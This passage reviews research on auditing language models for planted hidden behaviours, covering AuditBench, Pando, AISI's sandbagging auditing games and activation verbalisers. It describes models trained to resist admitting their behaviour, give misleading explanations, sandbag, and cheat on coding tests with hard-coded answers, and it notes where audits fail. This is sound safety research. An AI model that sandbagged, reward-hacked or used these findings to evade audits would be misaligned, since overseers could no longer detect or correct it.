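| User sampling, assisted form | No | 53.2% |
| Text completion, assisted form | No | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Steering adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations while it writes. Steering meant to make the model more honest did worse than chat alone. Another form of steering was more useful, as were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, as did the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a network into the words they would favour if the network stopped there.

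The benefit of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average effect of internal tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The average benefit of internal tools disappeared with the stronger training. That training should have favoured them, because it taught the models to resist questioning but did not deliberately disguise their activations. Among the models with the stronger training, assisted text completion still succeeded in 82.6% of runs on the document-trained ones. On the conversation-trained ones, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

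Individual cases were more mixed than the averages. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder that revealed features related to regulation, and 14 with activation oracles. Two of the assisted black-box tools each led to 15 successes. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, no internal tool helped. On the versions with milder training, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with assisted user sampling, because the model generated user messages in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic.

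### Evidence the agent couldn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether a tool's output contained good evidence before an agent tried to use it. Even when it did, the agent often failed to guess correctly.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have used simple text completion, it never did. Some other tools produced false leads. Models steered towards honesty, for example, often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating these. In another case, a model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, a useful clue, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

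The agent could waste black-box evidence in the same way. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent received summaries that described this directly, but it mistook the enthusiasm for flattery and missed the planted behaviour.

AuditBench therefore measures a tool and its user together. A more capable investigator might get more from the same activations, but it might also write better prompts, so it isn't obvious whether internal access or questioning from outside would improve more.

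### Pando and the model's own explanations

In AuditBench, the agent could learn a lot from what the model wrote. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this source of information in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those facts.

A third of the models learned to explain their decisions accurately, another third learned to give a confident explanation based on facts the rule did not use, and the rest had no training in explanation. For each model, an investigator saw ten random inputs with the model's decisions and, in most conditions, the output of one tool on those inputs. The investigator then had to infer the rule and predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

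| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | No trained explanation | Accurate explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of the gradient | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
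| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps how internal features affect each other | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were accurate, reading them worked better than any internal tool. When they were missing or misleading, relevance patching gave the best results in the table, but it was only 4 to 5 points better than using the ten decisions alone. The other internal readouts added almost nothing.

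Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any internal tool could add:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

$Y$ is the model's decision on a new input $X$, $W$ is the tool's output, $D$ is the set of decisions the investigator has seen, and $V$ is the model's explanation. $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already has $X$, $D$ and $V$. If $I$ is 0.005 nats, even a perfect investigator can gain at most 5 percentage points from the tool. If the explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help, however accurately it describes the activations.

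Zhong and colleagues also examined why the gradient helped. They scored the importance of each fact about a car and measured what made the scores vary. Whether the rule used the fact accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but only 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. Almost half the variation in logit lens scores came from which fact was being scored. The logit lens could show that the model had represented the car's colour, for example, without showing whether colour affected the decision.

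This result only partly supports looking inside the model, because a gradient describes how the output depends on the input, not the steps between them. The investigator in Pando also couldn't choose its own queries, whereas an ordinary black-box auditor could change one fact at a time and see which changes reversed the decision.

A simple program did well even without new queries. It listed decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and let them vote on each new input. Its accuracy was 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, close to that of the gradient methods in two of them. However, its design specified what kind of rule to look for, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

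### Deliberate underperformance

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained some models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, and another team tried to identify them. The investigators had very little success with black-box methods. White-box methods were more promising, but the first team found ways to cause false alarms, and the investigators lost confidence in these methods.

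Further training could restore the hidden abilities. It also improved some of the models with no hidden abilities, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had any.

The difference from AuditBench makes sense given what the investigators had to find. Flattery appears in a model's replies, so enough varied prompts will produce it. A model that underperforms on purpose can look like a weaker model, and its answers may contain nothing unusual. However, the exercise used training to imitate sandbagging, and the Institute points out that a model that had to reason about when to underperform might be easier to catch.

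### Descriptions that don't need the activations

Activation oracles are one of several methods that put a model's internal states into words. In these methods, a second language model, called a verbaliser, receives the activations of the model under study and answers questions about them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether common tests of these methods require the activations.

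In one kind of test, the model under study reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency. Li and colleagues compared two verbalisation methods with a language model that received the original text and the question but no activations. These are the average scores over six kinds of question:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
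| LIT, which trains the verbaliser to read activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, which needs no extra training | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Original text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a verbaliser has found anything beyond the input. The verbaliser may recover the text from the activations and then answer from its own general knowledge. To show that this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text. Answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate as the verbalisers' own on several kinds of question.

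They then trained a model on facts about invented people, facts that the verbalisers couldn't have already learned. Both methods scored zero on every question about these people. In the reverse test, the verbalisers had learned the facts and the model under study had not. A faithful translation of the activations should have scored about zero, but the verbalisers gave matching answers 12% to 50% of the time. Some of these could have been lucky guesses, but the rest suggest that a verbaliser can attribute its own knowledge to the model it is supposed to describe.

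Li and colleagues tested small models and mostly factual questions, and they don't conclude that verbalisation is useless. Their objection also applies less to AuditBench, whose activation oracles read activations from generic prompts. The text of those prompts should contain few clues to the planted behaviour, so when an oracle helped the agent find the bias against regulation, the clue probably came from the activations.

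### Why the results conflict

Whether access to a model's internals helps depends partly on how researchers plant the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Internal tools still found the habit much more easily in some models than in others, and the training method that made it easiest to find varied by habit.

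Teaching the habit indirectly made the largest difference. Szablewski and colleagues took models with a planted habit and trained other models on their replies. An AI investigator using activation oracles correctly identified the habit 41.1% of the time, on average, in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the models trained on their replies. The researchers suggest that the unnatural style of the original training data leaves traces that internal tools can detect, and that these traces don't pass to a model that learns only from another's ordinary replies. If so, tests on directly trained models overstate how well internal tools would find a flaw that arose by accident. However, the evidence comes from models with only about a billion weights.

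Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make internal tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of the Pando models that had no training in explanation. Training them to reply with a single "yes" or "no" had made them worse at ordinary conversation. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most general ability. This is a correlation, but the logit lens may have done poorly in Pando partly because the models were damaged.

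The results also depend on whether a model reveals its behaviour when prompted. Wang and colleagues planted biases in models that answered medical questions, such as a tendency to give Asian patients lower doses. They measured how often a model's step-by-step reasoning openly used the bias, then had an AI agent audit 163 models. The more often a model's reasoning did this, the better the agent did with black-box access alone (correlation 0.79). All three internal tools they tried helped to uncover the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it harder to uncover a bias based on age.

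This fits Pando, where internal tools added little because the explanations were already accurate, and the sandbagging exercise, where the models' answers revealed almost nothing. It also means that the choice of behaviour alone can make a test favour either internal access or outside questioning.

Finally, the tests compare different kinds of access:

| Test | What black-box investigators could do | What white-box investigators had |
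|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's game | Query the model | The weights and the training data |
| AuditBench | Chat freely, with or without one black-box tool | The same chat and one internal tool |
| Pando | See ten decisions on random inputs | The same decisions and one internal readout |
| Sandbagging exercise | Study test records and prompt the model | The model's activations |

AuditBench gave the agent ordinary chat and only one extra tool at a time. Assisted prompting helped more than an internal tool did, but AuditBench didn't test whether an internal tool would still help an agent that already had assisted prompting.

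"Black-box" methods also include some that most outsiders can't use. The best tools in AuditBench let the agent write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format entirely. Someone limited to a company's chat website can't do either, and would be closer to the agent with ordinary chat, which succeeded 35.5% of the time.
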